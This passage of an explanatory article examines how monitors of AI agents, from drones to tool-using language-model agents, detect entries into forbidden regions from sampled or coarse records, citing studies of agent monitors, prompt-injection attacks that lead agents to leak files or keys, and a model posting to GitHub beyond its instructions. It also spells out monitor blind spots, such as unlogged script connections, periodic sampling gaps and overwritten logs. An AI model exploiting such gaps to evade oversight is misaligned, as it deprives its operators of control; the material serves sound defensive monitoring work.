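# Monitoring AI agents against forbidden regions when observation is sampled or coarse

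## The monitoring problem and its basic terms

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, often over many steps and without a person approving each one. Its operators usually put some places or resources off limits. For example, a delivery drone must keep out of the airspace around an airport. A software agent, meaning a language model that acts by calling tools such as a shell or a browser, may contact only the hosts on a list. Someone then has to check whether the agent kept to the limit, usually from incomplete evidence.

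The drone sends its position to a ground station every ten seconds and nothing in between. The software agent's tool calls go into a log, but programs the agent starts can open their own connections, and some log entries hold only part of an address. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a breach, in which a model told to post only to Slack opened a public pull request on GitHub.

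Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from runtime verification, the study of how to check systems as they run. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) treat uncertainty as central to the field, because a monitor typically observes only part of what the system does and may therefore reach no conclusion.

### States, visits and verdicts

The *state* is everything about the agent and its surroundings at one moment that the rule depends on. For the drone, position and altitude are enough. For the software agent, the host name alone may not be. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) shows this with three shell commands. The agent uploads a status report to GitHub, copies a confidential inventory over the report file, and uploads the file again with the same command. The first upload is harmless, but the second leaks the inventory. A state consisting only of host and command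 cannot distinguish the two uploads, so it also needs a label for what the file currently contains.

The *forbidden region*, written F, is the set of states the agent must never be in. A *run* is one execution of the agent on one task, and a *visit* is one continuous stay inside F, from entry to exit. One run can contain several visits. The drone's visit may last a minute, while the software agent's lasts only as long as a connection stays open, which can be a fraction of a second.

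A *monitor* takes observations of a run and returns a *verdict* on a stretch of it. The verdict depends on which courses of events could have produced the observations. It is *violated* if all of these courses enter F, *clear* if none does, and *unknown* if only some do. Which courses are possible depends on assumptions about the agent, such as the drone's top speed, so the verdict is reliable only if those assumptions hold.

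Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer (2020) build monitors on this principle in *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams*. Their example, from ordinary programs, is the rule that a program stepping through a collection of items may not change the collection and then take another step. If c stands for starting to step through, n for taking the next item and u for an update, a violation is a u followed directly by an n. Suppose the log loses some events but keeps a count of them. The record "c, two lost events, u, n" is a violation whatever the lost events were. The run c n n u n n u n breaks the rule twice, but if the log loses the third and fourth events and the last two, what remains is "c, n, two lost, n, n, two lost". A harmless run of c followed only by n's would leave the same record. Their monitor reports a violation only when every possible completion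 of the record is one, so it never raises a false alarm. Here it reports nothing, which means only that it can't tell whether a violation occurred. An operator could easily mistake this for a sign that the run was clean, because the two look alike on a dashboard.

The literature also uses a third verdict in another sense. *Time-triggered Runtime Verification*, by Bonakdarpour, Navabpour and Fischmeister, uses a logic whose values are true, false and "?", where "?" means that the run is unfinished and the result could still be true or false. The rule "never contact an unlisted host" therefore stays at "?" throughout a fully observed run with no violations, since the next step might break it. The middle value in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, by Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), is likewise compatible with an obligation that is still pending. *Unknown*, as defined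 above, means that the stretch is over and the observations do not determine what happened in it. An hour with a complete log and no entry into the forbidden region is clear, even if the agent is still at work.

### Gaps and merged states

Observation fails in two ways, which call for different repairs. A *sample* is an observation of the state at one moment, and the *sampling interval* T is the time between successive samples. The monitor observes nothing during the *gap* between them. A *coarse record* may cover every moment, but it merges states that the monitor needs to tell apart. The survey *Uncertainty in runtime verification* (Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, 2023) makes a similar distinction between incomplete traces and traces with imprecise events, where a trace is the recorded sequence of events. *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (Leucker, Sánchez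 and colleagues, 2019) handles both problems by computing with the set of everything that could have happened.

The first case is sampling. A drone that flies at up to 15 metres per second and reports its position every ten seconds can cover 150 metres between reports. If it cuts 60 metres across a corner of the no-fly zone at full speed, it is inside for four seconds. If no report falls in those four seconds, every position on the ground station's screen is outside the zone. A visit that the monitor never reports is called a *missed visit*.

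A gap can also produce a *false alarm*, a report of a violation when the agent did not enter the zone. Suppose two successive reports place a drone just outside the zone on either side of a square corner, each about 70 metres from the corner. A monitor that joins the reports with a straight line draws a path of about 100 metres through the zone. The drone actually flew about 140 metres around the corner, which it can do in the ten seconds between reports. The error came from the monitor's straight line, since both reports were correct. When a rule depends on earlier events, a missing event can by itself cause a false alarm. If the agent may contact a certain host only after a person approves, and the log drops the approval, a permitted contact looks like a violation.

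Coarse observation causes the same two errors, missed violations and false alarms. Suppose the software agent may use the company's wiki but not its payroll server, and the log records only the domain, which the two hosts share. A monitor that accepts this entry will miss visits to payroll, and one that rejects it will raise false alarms about visits to the wiki. Similarly, the drone's position report may give only a grid cell that straddles the edge of the forbidden zone. Reporting the same cell more often does not show which side of the edge the drone is on.

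Monitors for real agents make both errors. System calls, a program's requests to the operating system, do not generally reveal which bytes went where. Sistla and colleagues' monitor therefore treats data as copied whenever a script reads one file and then writes another, even if the written bytes are unrelated to the first file. They accept some false alarms to avoid missing a flow, and measured false-positive rates of 2.3% and 5.0% on two benchmarks for coding agents.

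*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a missed violation. An agent is about to send text that draws on two user messages, and a classifier puts the chance that they contain protected information at 0.45 for one and 0.25 for the other. A monitor that applies a threshold of 0.5 to each message records "no" twice and allows the call. Yet the chance that at least one message is sensitive would be about 0.59 if the two were independent, and it could be as high as 0.70. The threshold gives the same "no" to a message that is probably harmless and to one with nearly even odds of being sensitive, and no later step in the monitor can recover the difference.

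The two defects can also occur together. The log that keeps a count of lost events, for example, is a coarse record of a gap. This overlap is one reason a single definition of the verdicts has to cover both defects.

### Monitors that run on a clock and monitors that run on events

A *time-triggered monitor* observes the agent at times set by a clock, as the ground station does when it polls the drone. An *event-triggered monitor* runs at every relevant action or change of state, like a filter that checks each of the software agent's tool calls.

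The advantage of monitoring at fixed intervals is predictability. Bonakdarpour and colleagues write for real-time systems, such as control software with hard deadlines, where events can arrive in bursts and each one would trigger the monitor at an unplanned time. Their monitor instead wakes at a fixed period. If a variable changes twice between two samples, the monitor sees only the last value. To prevent this, they analyse the program beforehand, find the shortest possible time between two instructions that change a monitored variable, and use it as the longest safe sampling interval. This works because the program is fixed and its instructions have known minimum running times. Drones and language-model agents have no such minimum, because a drone can clip the corner of a forbidden region for an arbitrarily short time and an agent writes new programs as it goes.

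Another of their techniques carries over better. The program stores its changes in a small memory, and the monitor reads the whole history when it wakes, so it can run less often. Reading a complete log once an hour can delay detection by up to an hour but leaves no gaps. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes current computer-use agents as receiving a screenshot every three to five seconds, which leaves gaps however promptly anyone reads the screenshots.

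*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes the classic event-triggered design, the execution monitor. A small automaton, a machine with a set of states and rules for moving between them, runs alongside the target program and receives each step as an input before the target takes it. If the automaton has a move for that input, the step goes ahead and the automaton updates its state. Otherwise, the monitor terminates the target. Schneider's example policy forbids sending messages after reading a file. It needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and the "file read" state has no move for "send". A fixed list of permitted hosts needs only one state.

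Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules whose violation shows after finitely many steps and which no later behaviour can repair. "Never enter F" is such a rule. Not every safety property is enforceable, though, because the monitor must be able to stop the target, receive every relevant step, and be protected from tampering by the target.

Several groups have applied the design to tool calls. In the usual cycle, as Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe it, the monitor suspends the proposed call, works out the state it would lead to, and checks that state against the policy. If the state is forbidden, the monitor blocks the call and tells the agent why. Otherwise, the call runs. Xiao and colleagues compile their rules into automata that either block calls as the agent proposes them or replay a recorded trace afterwards. They prove that,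 for safety rules whose assumptions about the environment hold, replaying a complete trace finds a violation if and only if the live check would have.

Such a monitor observes every call that passes through it, but it can miss what a call sets off. If an agent calls the shell once to run a script it has just written, the monitor receives one call, though the script may then open forty connections, none of which is a tool call. *Agent-Warden* (2026) names generated scripts, native binaries and child processes as sources of operations that may be absent from an application's trace, and *AgentSight* (2025) describes application-level tracing as unable to capture system actions outside the agent's own process. Schneider had warned more generally that there may be many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the definition of "send"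 must include them all.

The remedy is to monitor at a lower level that every route must pass through. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs the whole agent in a small virtual machine and checks file and network operations at its boundary, so that a tool call and a script produce the same kind of event. Sistla and colleagues run each command on a disposable layer over the file system, trace its system calls and hold its network requests at a proxy. They report that their monitor stopped every attack in scope, but the scope covers only runs in which the tracer captured all the actions. The result is therefore evidence about the policy and the inference behind it, and much weaker evidence about coverage. The monitor can block contact with background services and databases, but it cannot trace in detail what happens inside them.

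### Why observation stays incomplete

Computational overhead is the most common reason for incomplete observation. If a rule depends on arbitrary details of a program's state, Schneider's monitor has to run at every machine instruction. Delay matters when the agent has deadlines. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013) considers programs whose operators temporarily switch off the monitor to limit its overhead, deliberately leaving gaps in observation. Bandwidth limits what a distant monitor receives. Bartocci (2013), in *Sampling-based Decentralized Monitoring for Networked Embedded Systems*, judges it infeasible in many applications to send every event to a central component, and Kushwaha and colleagues add that networks lose and reorder messages.

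Privacy tends to make records coarse. A company may strip message texts or exact file names from a log before a monitor, or the contractor who runs it, is allowed to read it. In *Runtime Verification Under Access Restrictions*, Taleb, Khoury and Hallé model such a filter as a proxy that replaces an event with a set of possible events, which shows what the monitor cannot distinguish. Some systems are also inaccessible. The operator of a software agent can log a request sent to another company's server, but not what the server does with it.

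### Detecting an entry and preventing one

*Detection* means that the monitor reports an entry after it happens, and the *detection delay* is the time between the entry and the report. *Prevention* means that the entry never happens. It requires both notice before the step and the power to stop it, and sampled observation often provides neither. By the time the ground station learns that the drone is inside the zone, the drone may have been there for almost ten seconds, and ordering it to turn back does not undo the time it spent there.

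A monitor has more time to judge the actions of software agents, because it can hold an action before it takes effect. Hempel and colleagues observe that the monitor only has to decide before the action becomes irreversible. In their example, an agent follows a guide from an untrusted source and installs a hook, a script that runs at every commit to a code repository. Many legitimate projects also install hooks. The monitor keeps the hook in a staging area and lets the agent carry on. At the next commit, the hook tries to send out a private key and the policy blocks it. A language model or a person then reviews the evidence and discards the hook. If the agent needs the answer to a request immediately, the monitor has to decide before the request goes out.

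On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads, the system cut the attackers' success rate from 47.0% to 2.7% and added one to two milliseconds per operation. Agents completed 85.1% of the harmless tasks. A strict version that refused everything it could not confirm as acceptable under the policy gave about the same protection, but its agents completed only 42.7% of those tasks. When a monitor only reports, someone has to spend time investigating a false alarm, but when it blocks actions, a false alarm can make the agent fail its task.

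The designer of a monitor first decides what to record and how to interpret a coarse record. The designer then works out how much sampling misses, when they can rule out an unseen entry into the forbidden region, and how to estimate its probability when they can't. Those answers determine when to observe the agent and at what point the monitor should raise an alarm. Finally, the designer tests the monitor and judges what it can establish.

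## Choosing what to record and reading coarse records

The designer has to choose the record before the monitor, because the record limits what any monitor can detect. To check a proposed record, the designer can compare two possible histories, one in which the agent entered the forbidden region and one in which it did not. If both leave the same record, no monitor can tell them apart from it. A verdict of "violated" or "clear" would be wrong for one of them, so the only correct verdict is "unknown".

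### The same-record test

Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, states this test as a proposition. Let q map a complete run to its record, and let f give the true answer to whether the run entered F. A checker h that reads only the record is correct if f(run) = h(q(run)) for every run. Such a checker exists exactly when all runs that share a record also share the same true answer. If h exists, it gives the same answer to runs with the same record, so their true answers must match. Conversely, if all runs with a given record have the same true answer, h can return that answer. Huang adds that a checker may be hard to find or compute even when one exists.

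An example in *Runtime Verification* shows that a small difference in a record can determine whether it passes the test. A system normally emits the signal p at every step, and the observer cannot see errors directly. If a step with an error also emits p, the observer sees an unbroken string of p's, just as in a fault-free run. If the step with the error does not emit p, an observer who receives an entry for every step sees a blank and can infer the error. But if the log omits blank entries, the observer again sees only an unbroken string of p's. An operator who has to redact a log for privacy should therefore replace a sensitive entry with a timestamped placeholder instead of deleting the line.

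A record can also pass the test but reveal an error too late to be useful. In another system from the lecture notes, every error eventually leads to a distinctive signal r, but any number of p's may come first. The observer will always learn of the error, but there is no upper limit on how long that takes.

### Final states and histories

A snapshot of the file system at the end of a run is a common record, but for many rules it can't always distinguish a run that broke the rule from one that didn't. Suppose a software agent is forbidden to copy payroll data. If it copies the payroll file into its working folder, uploads the copy and leaves it there, the snapshot shows the copy. If it deletes the copy after the upload, the snapshot lists the same files as it would if the agent had never touched payroll. Taking another snapshot before the run does not help, because the copy is absent from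 both.

Benchmarks for agents often rely on final states because a program can compare them automatically. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives agents 507 business tasks, such as handling returns and refunds, and evaluates each one mainly by comparing the databases the agent leaves behind with a reference state. Thirty tasks also check the agent's final response, because the databases alone would not show, for instance, that the agent had disclosed a hotel's confidential classification. Final states can show whether the agent finished the job, but they may not show whether it took a forbidden route.

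Huang describes such a case from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The agent reads that the contract for a phone line has ended, restores the line anyway and gets credit for a success. Across 456 telecom runs, the benchmark's outcome check flagged 231. When Huang added a program that compared the full log with the rules, the two checks together flagged 391. Two further methods brought the total to 407, and Huang warns against reading the remaining 49 as evidence of compliance.

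However, many of the broken rules that an outcome check misses are minor. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) examines a run in which a customer asked an airline's agent to cancel two duplicate bookings. The agent cancelled the right ones and received a perfect score. The paper's tool, which extracts rules from the agent's instructions and checks the log against them, flagged the agent for making a subjective comment, writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call, and not looking up the bookings again afterwards. Skipping that last check could matter if a cancellation failed silently. None of these breaches is an entry into a forbidden region, so counts of procedural breaches overstate how often agents enter one.

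Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, compared the two kinds of record using two judges that shared the same language model and the same list of harms. The log judge read the log of the agent's actions and messages. The state judge could not read the log but could inspect the files and other data the agent had left behind. Of 127 harmful runs on which both reached a verdict, both judges caught 66, the state judge alone caught 33, the log judge alone caught 10, and neither caught 18.

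The runs that only one judge caught show where each record is weak. Only the state judge caught a run in which the agent replaced the user's payment card with a decoy, because the replacement looked like an ordinary write in the log. In eight of the ten runs that only the log judge caught, the harm was the agent's compliance with an instruction, which did not change its environment. Neither judge caught a run in which the agent deleted documents. The state judge could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. A snapshot from before the run would have helped, because it would have shown the documents.

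These numbers reflect both the limits of the records and the judges' mistakes. On two of the three test collections, the log judge missed 31 harms, and in 27 of those cases its stated reasons included that the action was authorised, instructed or routine. In those 27 cases, the evidence may well have been in the log, but the judge treated the action as acceptable. A record that passes the same-record test makes a correct verdict possible but does not guarantee one.

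Flagging a run as harmful whenever either judge reported harm caught 109 of the 127 harmful runs, or 86%. On the one collection with a large set of harmless runs, this raised false alarms from 6 of 86 for the log judge alone to 15. A single judge given both records investigated less, averaging 12.6 tool calls per run against 24.1 for the judge that had only the final state. It also caught slightly fewer harms than the two separate judges together, although on two of the collections the difference was only one or two runs. Setia and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the two verdicts separate and sending disagreements for review.

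### Reading positions from a grid

Suppose a no-fly zone is a square 1,000 metres wide, and the drone reports only which cell of a 100-metre grid it occupies. The grid is offset by half a cell, so each edge of the zone runs through the middle of a line of cells. In each direction, the zone covers nine complete cells and half a cell at each end, so it touches 11 × 11 = 121 cells and wholly contains 9 × 9 = 81.

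A report from one of the 81 inner cells means the drone is in the zone, and a report from outside all 121 cells means it is outside the zone at that moment. A report from any of the remaining 40 cells gives the verdict unknown. Of these boundary cells, 36 lie half inside the zone, and the four at the corners lie a quarter inside. Together they contain 0.19 square kilometres of forbidden airspace and 0.21 of permitted airspace.

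If the monitor's output must be yes or no, the designer must assign these cells to one side. Counting them as inside gives an *outer approximation*, a set of cells that covers the whole zone and some space around it. The monitor reports every position inside the zone, but it also raises false alarms. A drone that flies past, staying 40 metres outside the edge, sets off the alarm along the whole side. Counting the boundary cells as outside gives an *inner approximation*, which lies entirely inside the zone. Every alarm is correct, but the monitor misses 19% of the forbidden area. At 15 metres per second, a drone could fly the full length of one side, 40 metres inside the edge, for more than a minute without setting off an alarm.

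The drone that cuts 60 metres across a corner never leaves the boundary cells. The monitor misses this visit under the inner approximation, however often the drone reports, but catches it under the outer approximation if the drone reports even once during the visit.

The number of false alarms also depends on where drones fly. If drones were equally likely to be anywhere in the boundary cells, just under half of the reports from those cells would come from inside the zone. But operators plan routes around a no-fly zone, often close to its edge to save distance, so most reports from boundary cells will probably come from permitted airspace. A separate "unknown" verdict distinguishes these doubtful reports from the certain ones, so that someone can check neighbouring reports or ask the operator for a more precise position.

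A finer grid shrinks the doubtful area. With 10-metre cells, again offset by half a cell, there are 400 boundary cells, but they cover only 0.04 square kilometres instead of 0.4. Moving the original grid by 50 metres works even better and requires no extra data. The zone then consists of exactly 100 whole cells, and no report is ambiguous except for readings exactly on the edge. Aligning the grid lines with the rule's boundary therefore matters more for the verdict than using smaller cells.

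Records of software agents work the same way. In the earlier example, the company's wiki and its payroll server share a domain, so a log of domains has one "cell" that contains both permitted and forbidden hosts. Logging full host names separates them. If host names are too sensitive to store, the software that writes the log can compare each one with the list and record only "permitted" or "not permitted". This passes the test for the current list and reveals very little else, but if the list changes, nobody can apply the new list to the old entries.

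### Summaries that keep the evidence

A monitor that receives a reading every second may store only one number a minute. Suppose each reading is a drone's signed distance from the edge of a forbidden zone, positive outside and negative inside. In one minute, the drone is 100 metres outside for 54 readings and 10 metres inside for 6. The average is (54 × 100 − 6 × 10) / 60 = 89 metres outside. A drone that stayed 89 metres outside for the whole minute would leave the same record, so the average doesn't show whether the drone entered the zone. Storing the last reading of the minute shows the entry only if the drone is inside the zone at that moment.

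The minimum of the same readings is −10 metres, which shows that the drone entered the region. It takes no more space than the average and is easy to combine, since the minimum for an hour is the smallest of the 60 minimums for its minutes. It does not show how long the drone was inside or how many visits it made, so an operator who needs to judge how serious an entry was might also store the number of readings inside. The sign is essential because, if the drone reports only how far it is from the edge, 10 metres inside and 10 metres outside become the same reading.

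The minimum works because a single forbidden reading shows that the agent entered the region, and no later reading can raise the minimum. An average can hide that reading because later safe readings dilute it, and the last value loses it when the next reading replaces it. A log of fixed size that overwrites its oldest entries can also lose the evidence, because an agent or ordinary heavy activity can generate enough new entries to push it out before anyone reads it.

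For the software agent, the set of all hosts contacted serves the same purpose as the minimum. The monitor adds each new host and never removes one, and the run broke the rule if the set contains a host that isn't on the permitted list. A count of distinct hosts would not be enough, because two permitted hosts and one forbidden host give the same count as three permitted hosts. A list of the ten hosts with the most traffic would also be a poor record, because it could omit a forbidden host that the agent contacted only briefly.

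Whether a summary keeps enough information depends on the rule. Suppose the agent may contact a partner's server only after approval. An unordered set of events is not enough to check this rule, because it omits whether approval or contact came first. The times of the first approval and first contact are enough if one approval covers the rest of the run, but if a person can withdraw approval and grant it again, the monitor needs the full sequence of events.

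An *append-only log* keeps that sequence, because programs can add entries to it but can't remove them. When the agent creates a file and then deletes it, the log gains two entries, while the file system returns to its earlier state. This works only if the agent can't alter or delete the log. The log also grows without limit, which is why operators use summaries.

### Written summaries

Language models can summarise long records in prose. Anthropic introduced a system that does this alongside its computer-use feature, which lets its model Claude operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's two stages. A model first condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a few hundred tokens covering what the user wanted and what happened. It then reads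 many of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, citing representative interactions. The report includes a harm rating, which helps staff decide what to review.

This design suits harms that emerge only from many interactions. Clicking a button on a web page might be part of a software test or of a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and a single interaction may not show which. The system can also flag harms that its instructions do not explicitly mention, as it did in one case with attempts to buy precursors for explosives.

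To check the first stage, Anthropic's staff compared summaries with the original interactions, using examples from real use and from internal attempts to misuse the system. They rated whether each summary was accurate (invented nothing) and complete (included everything important) as "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No". Counting "Yes" and "Mostly" as good enough, they found 96% of the summaries sufficiently accurate and 98% sufficiently complete.

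The 98% is a share of summaries, not the share of violations that the summaries preserve, and most interactions contain no violation. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 interactions include a brief contact with a forbidden host and that the summaries omit all 10 contacts but are otherwise faultless. Then 99% of the summaries are complete, but the monitor's recall, the share of violations it catches, is zero. The "Mostly" rating also allows for minor omissions, and a half-second connection can look minor in the account of a long task, even if it is the only event the rule is about.

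The second stage is harder still to assess, as Sumers and colleagues acknowledge. Reviewers began with the report on a user's overall activity. If they agreed that it pointed to a possible violation, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. They found the reports highly reliable as indicators of usage patterns. But because they read the underlying interactions mainly when a report had already raised suspicion, the procedure provides little evidence about entries that the reports leave out. An operator who uses written summaries to enforce a list of hosts could have a simple program extract every host from the original record and attach the list to each summary. This takes little computation, and the language model would only have to explain the contacts that the program had found.

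### Rules that depend on several steps

Some actions are forbidden only because of what came before them, like the second upload of the status report in Sistla and colleagues' example. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. When the agent asks to send the report to the auditor, the tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable.

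Their monitor therefore records the ancestry of each file. A new file inherits the ancestors of everything the agent read to produce it, a cautious assumption much like that of Sistla and colleagues. Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor works out its combined effect and compares it with the user's instructions. If the ancestry needed for the decision is incomplete, the monitor returns UNKNOWN.

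The monitor's test set contained 120 points at which an agent was about to break a rule and 120 matched harmless ones. The monitor caught 38 of 40 local violations, which were visible in the action itself, and 69 of 80 cumulative ones, which depended on earlier steps. It missed 7 of the remaining 13 violations outright and returned UNKNOWN for the other 6. Among the harmless cases, it raised 5 false alerts and returned UNKNOWN twice. The 240 cases came from 24 pairs of templates with five scripted variants each, so they are much less varied than their number suggests.

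When the researchers removed the links between files from the record, the monitor caught 48 of the 80 cumulative violations. When they removed all memory of earlier steps, it caught 16. With incomplete observations, it caught 51 and raised 8 false alerts in 120 harmless cases. The researchers also tested the monitor as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. With incomplete observations, agents carried out 8 forbidden effects in 120 malicious runs, compared with 6 for the same agent under full observation. The small increase suggests that many of the lost detections became unknowns, which the gate also blocked. But agents completed only 76.7% of the harmless tasks, down from between 83% and 88% with full observation.

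People reading the evidence need the earlier steps as much as the monitor does. In a separate experiment, Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's actions. Those who saw only a short description of the next action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact arguments, the user's instructions and a full log approved 32.5%. When an interface presented the same facts as a single statement of the consequences, linked to the supporting events, the rate was 24.2%. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance, as its 95% interval included zero.

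*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies more general rules to the sequence of tool calls. Its monitor stores each call as an event with the action's name, its arguments, whether it succeeded and a shortened output. A language model translates written instructions into formal rules such as "A only after B", and a logic solver checks the events against them. A rule can also require two events to concern the same object. In one example, an agent processing dashcam video estimated the camera's motion and used the estimate without validating it. The agent did validate its final output, which would have satisfied a rule that required any validation. The monitor detected the violation only because the rule required validation of that particular estimate.

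On 152 runs, the VIGIL monitor caught 69 of 72 violations and raised false alarms on 8 of 80 harmless runs. Two systems that judge each action as the agent proposes it caught 34 and 40 of the violations. On another benchmark, where most violations were visible in a single action, those two systems caught nearly as many as VIGIL. The extra history is therefore worth using mainly when the rules depend on it.

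Li and colleagues also tested a coarser record by removing the arguments of commands from the events. Recall fell from 95.8% to 63.9%, and the share of harmless runs with a false alarm rose from 10.0% to 16.2%. Without arguments, an event records that the agent ran a download command but not which host it contacted, so reading a permitted page and contacting a forbidden server produce the same event.

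One of the missed violations happened inside a script, and a log of tool calls does not record what happens there. The script created an archive and immediately deleted the original file, although the rules required an integrity check in between. Such gaps matter even more for rules about missing steps, because VIGIL treats anything absent from the record as not having happened. That inference is sound only if the record is complete, as the researchers assume. If the agent's only network connection opens inside a script, the recorded list of connections will be empty, and the monitor will treat the agent as having made none.

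### Where to place observations

When recording every step costs too much, the designer has to decide which steps to observe. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, study this choice for systems in which several language-model agents work together. They divide a run into stages and describe each stage k by a hidden state x<sub>k</sub>, which depends on the state before it, the information entering the stage, and any fault z<sub>k</sub> that arises there. Later stages may preserve, amplify or weaken the effects of a fault. In simplified form, the effect of a fault at stage k on what the monitor observes at a later stage m is

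C<sub>m</sub> F<sub>m</sub> F<sub>m−1</sub> … F<sub>k+1</sub> H<sub>k</sub> z<sub>k</sub>.

Here, H<sub>k</sub> describes how the fault enters the state, each F describes how one stage passes its state to the next, and C<sub>m</sub> specifies which part of the state is visible at stage m. The method chooses a limited set of stages whose observations together best distinguish the possible faults. Observing two stages that would reveal the same faults adds little over observing one.

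In a system with a central coordinating agent, observing 10% of the stages worked as well as observing all of them. In a system that used tools in a chain, broader coverage improved results. In a third set of runs, hiding the outputs of certain agents improved performance, apparently because those outputs obscured signs of a fault.

These results measure *fault attribution*, finding the step that caused a run to fail when the failure is already known. The task is hard even with full observation, and the method identified the exact step in only 39.3% of cases in the centrally coordinated system. The savings also depend on faults leaving traces in later stages. If an agent retrieves a wrong fact, the error may show in the reasoning and the final answer, so a monitor can skip the retrieval stage and still find evidence. But a brief contact with a forbidden host may change nothing that follows.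 The product of the matrices in the formula is then close to zero, and observations at later stages carry almost no information about the contact. To catch such contacts, the designer should observe the network proxy first, even if it reveals little about why tasks fail.

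## Calculating what sampling misses

A sample reveals a visit to the forbidden region only if the monitor takes it while the agent is inside. The chance of detection therefore depends on the length of the visit, d, and on the sampling times. The formulas below assume that any sample taken while the agent is inside shows the violation. If the record is coarse or the sensor makes errors, the true detection probabilities are lower.

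### The chance of catching one visit

Suppose the monitor samples every T seconds and its schedule has a random starting point. After the agent enters the region, the wait until the next sample is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T. The monitor catches the visit if the wait is shorter than d, so the detection probability is

min(1, d/T).

If a drone reports its position every T = 10 seconds and spends four seconds in the corner of a no-fly zone, there is a 40% chance that a report will show the visit. Halving T doubles that chance, up to 100%, and any visit longer than T will always be detected.

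A monitor can also sample at random times, at an average rate r, so that a sample is equally likely at every moment whatever happened before. To find the detection probability, divide the visit into n short slices. Each slice contains a sample with probability of about rd/n, so all of them are empty with probability (1 − rd/n)<sup>n</sup>. As the slices shrink, this approaches exp(−rd), and the monitor catches the visit with probability

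1 − exp(−rd).

*Framework for IP Performance Metrics* (Paxson, 1998) explains how to generate random sampling times with an average rate r for internet measurements. The program draws a random number U between 0 and 1, waits −log(U)/r, takes a measurement and repeats. If it starts each wait only after the measurement has finished, the real rate falls below r. For example, if a monitor is meant to sample once a minute on average but each check takes 15 seconds, it samples only once every 75 seconds on average. Its samples are always at least 15 seconds apart, so a 6-second visit to a forbidden region can contain at most one, and the chance of catching the visit drops from 9.5% to 6/75, or 8%.

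With one sample a minute, a fixed schedule catches a 6-second visit 10% of the time and random sampling catches it 9.5% of the time. For a 60-second visit, the figures are 100% and 63%. Both schedules average the same number of samples per visit, but random sampling sometimes puts two or three in the same visit, which leaves more visits with none.

Real visits vary in length. Under a fixed schedule, the monitor catches a visit that outlasts the wait for the next sample, so the overall detection probability is the average, over all waits x from 0 to T, of the chance that a visit lasts longer than x. If lengths follow an exponential distribution with mean m, that chance is exp(−x/m), and the average is

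(m/T)(1 − exp(−T/m)).

For random sampling, the corresponding formula is rm/(1 + rm). The table gives the detection probabilities for one sample a minute.

| Length of visit, or mean length | Fixed schedule, equal lengths | Random times, equal lengths | Fixed schedule, exponential lengths | Random times, exponential lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 10% | 9.5% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 30 seconds | 50% | 39% | 43% | 33% |
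| 60 seconds | 100% | 63% | 63% | 50% |
| 120 seconds | 100% | 86% | 79% | 67% |

A designer who puts the average visit length into min(1, d/T) may therefore overestimate the detection rate. If visits average 60 seconds, many are shorter and can escape detection, and the longer ones can't offset those misses because their detection probability can't exceed 100%.

### Repeated visits

If the monitor has a 10% chance of catching each visit and the outcomes are independent, it misses ten visits in a row with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35, so it has a 65% chance of catching at least one. The chance reaches 95% after 29 visits.

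If samples are taken at random and the agent does not react to them, whether one visit is caught is independent of whether another is, however the agent spaces its visits. The chance of catching at least one visit then depends only on the total time spent inside the region. Ten 6-second visits and one 60-second visit both give a 63% chance of detection.

With a fixed sampling schedule, whether detections are independent depends on the agent's timing. Suppose a scheduled task contacts a forbidden host for the first six seconds of every minute, and the monitor also samples once a minute. The monitor misses all 1,440 daily visits if it samples at the thirtieth second and catches all of them if it samples at the third. With a random starting point, it has a 10% chance of catching every visit and a 90% chance of catching none, so ten visits are no easier to detect than one. Paxson warns that this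 can happen whenever the two periods are equal or one is a multiple of the other.

Other combinations can also leave permanent blind spots. If the task repeats every 90 seconds and the monitor samples every 60, the samples fall at three points in the task's cycle, 30 seconds apart. A 6-second visit can fit between these points, so the monitor has a 20% chance (6/30) of ever catching it. When both periods are whole numbers of seconds, the spacing between the points is the greatest common divisor of the two periods. For the once-a-minute task, sampling every 61 seconds would reduce the spacing to one second, and the monitor would catch a visit within about an hour.

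Regular timing can help the monitor too. Ten 6-second visits that begin 66 seconds apart each fall on a different part of the minute and together cover all of it, so a monitor that samples once a minute catches exactly one.

*Network performance measurement with periodic streams* (Raisanen, Grotefeld and Morton, 2002) keeps the fixed interval but requires a new random starting time for each test. If the monitor of the once-a-minute task drew a new starting time every hour, it would have an independent 10% chance of catching a visit each hour, and a 65% chance of catching at least one within ten hours. The choice between this schedule and fully random times also depends on whether the agent can anticipate the samples.

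Changing the schedule doesn't help when all the visits go undetected for some other shared reason. If the drone loses its radio link behind the same hill on every delivery, the ground station will miss every entry there, no matter how many the drone makes.

### Time inside and the number of visits

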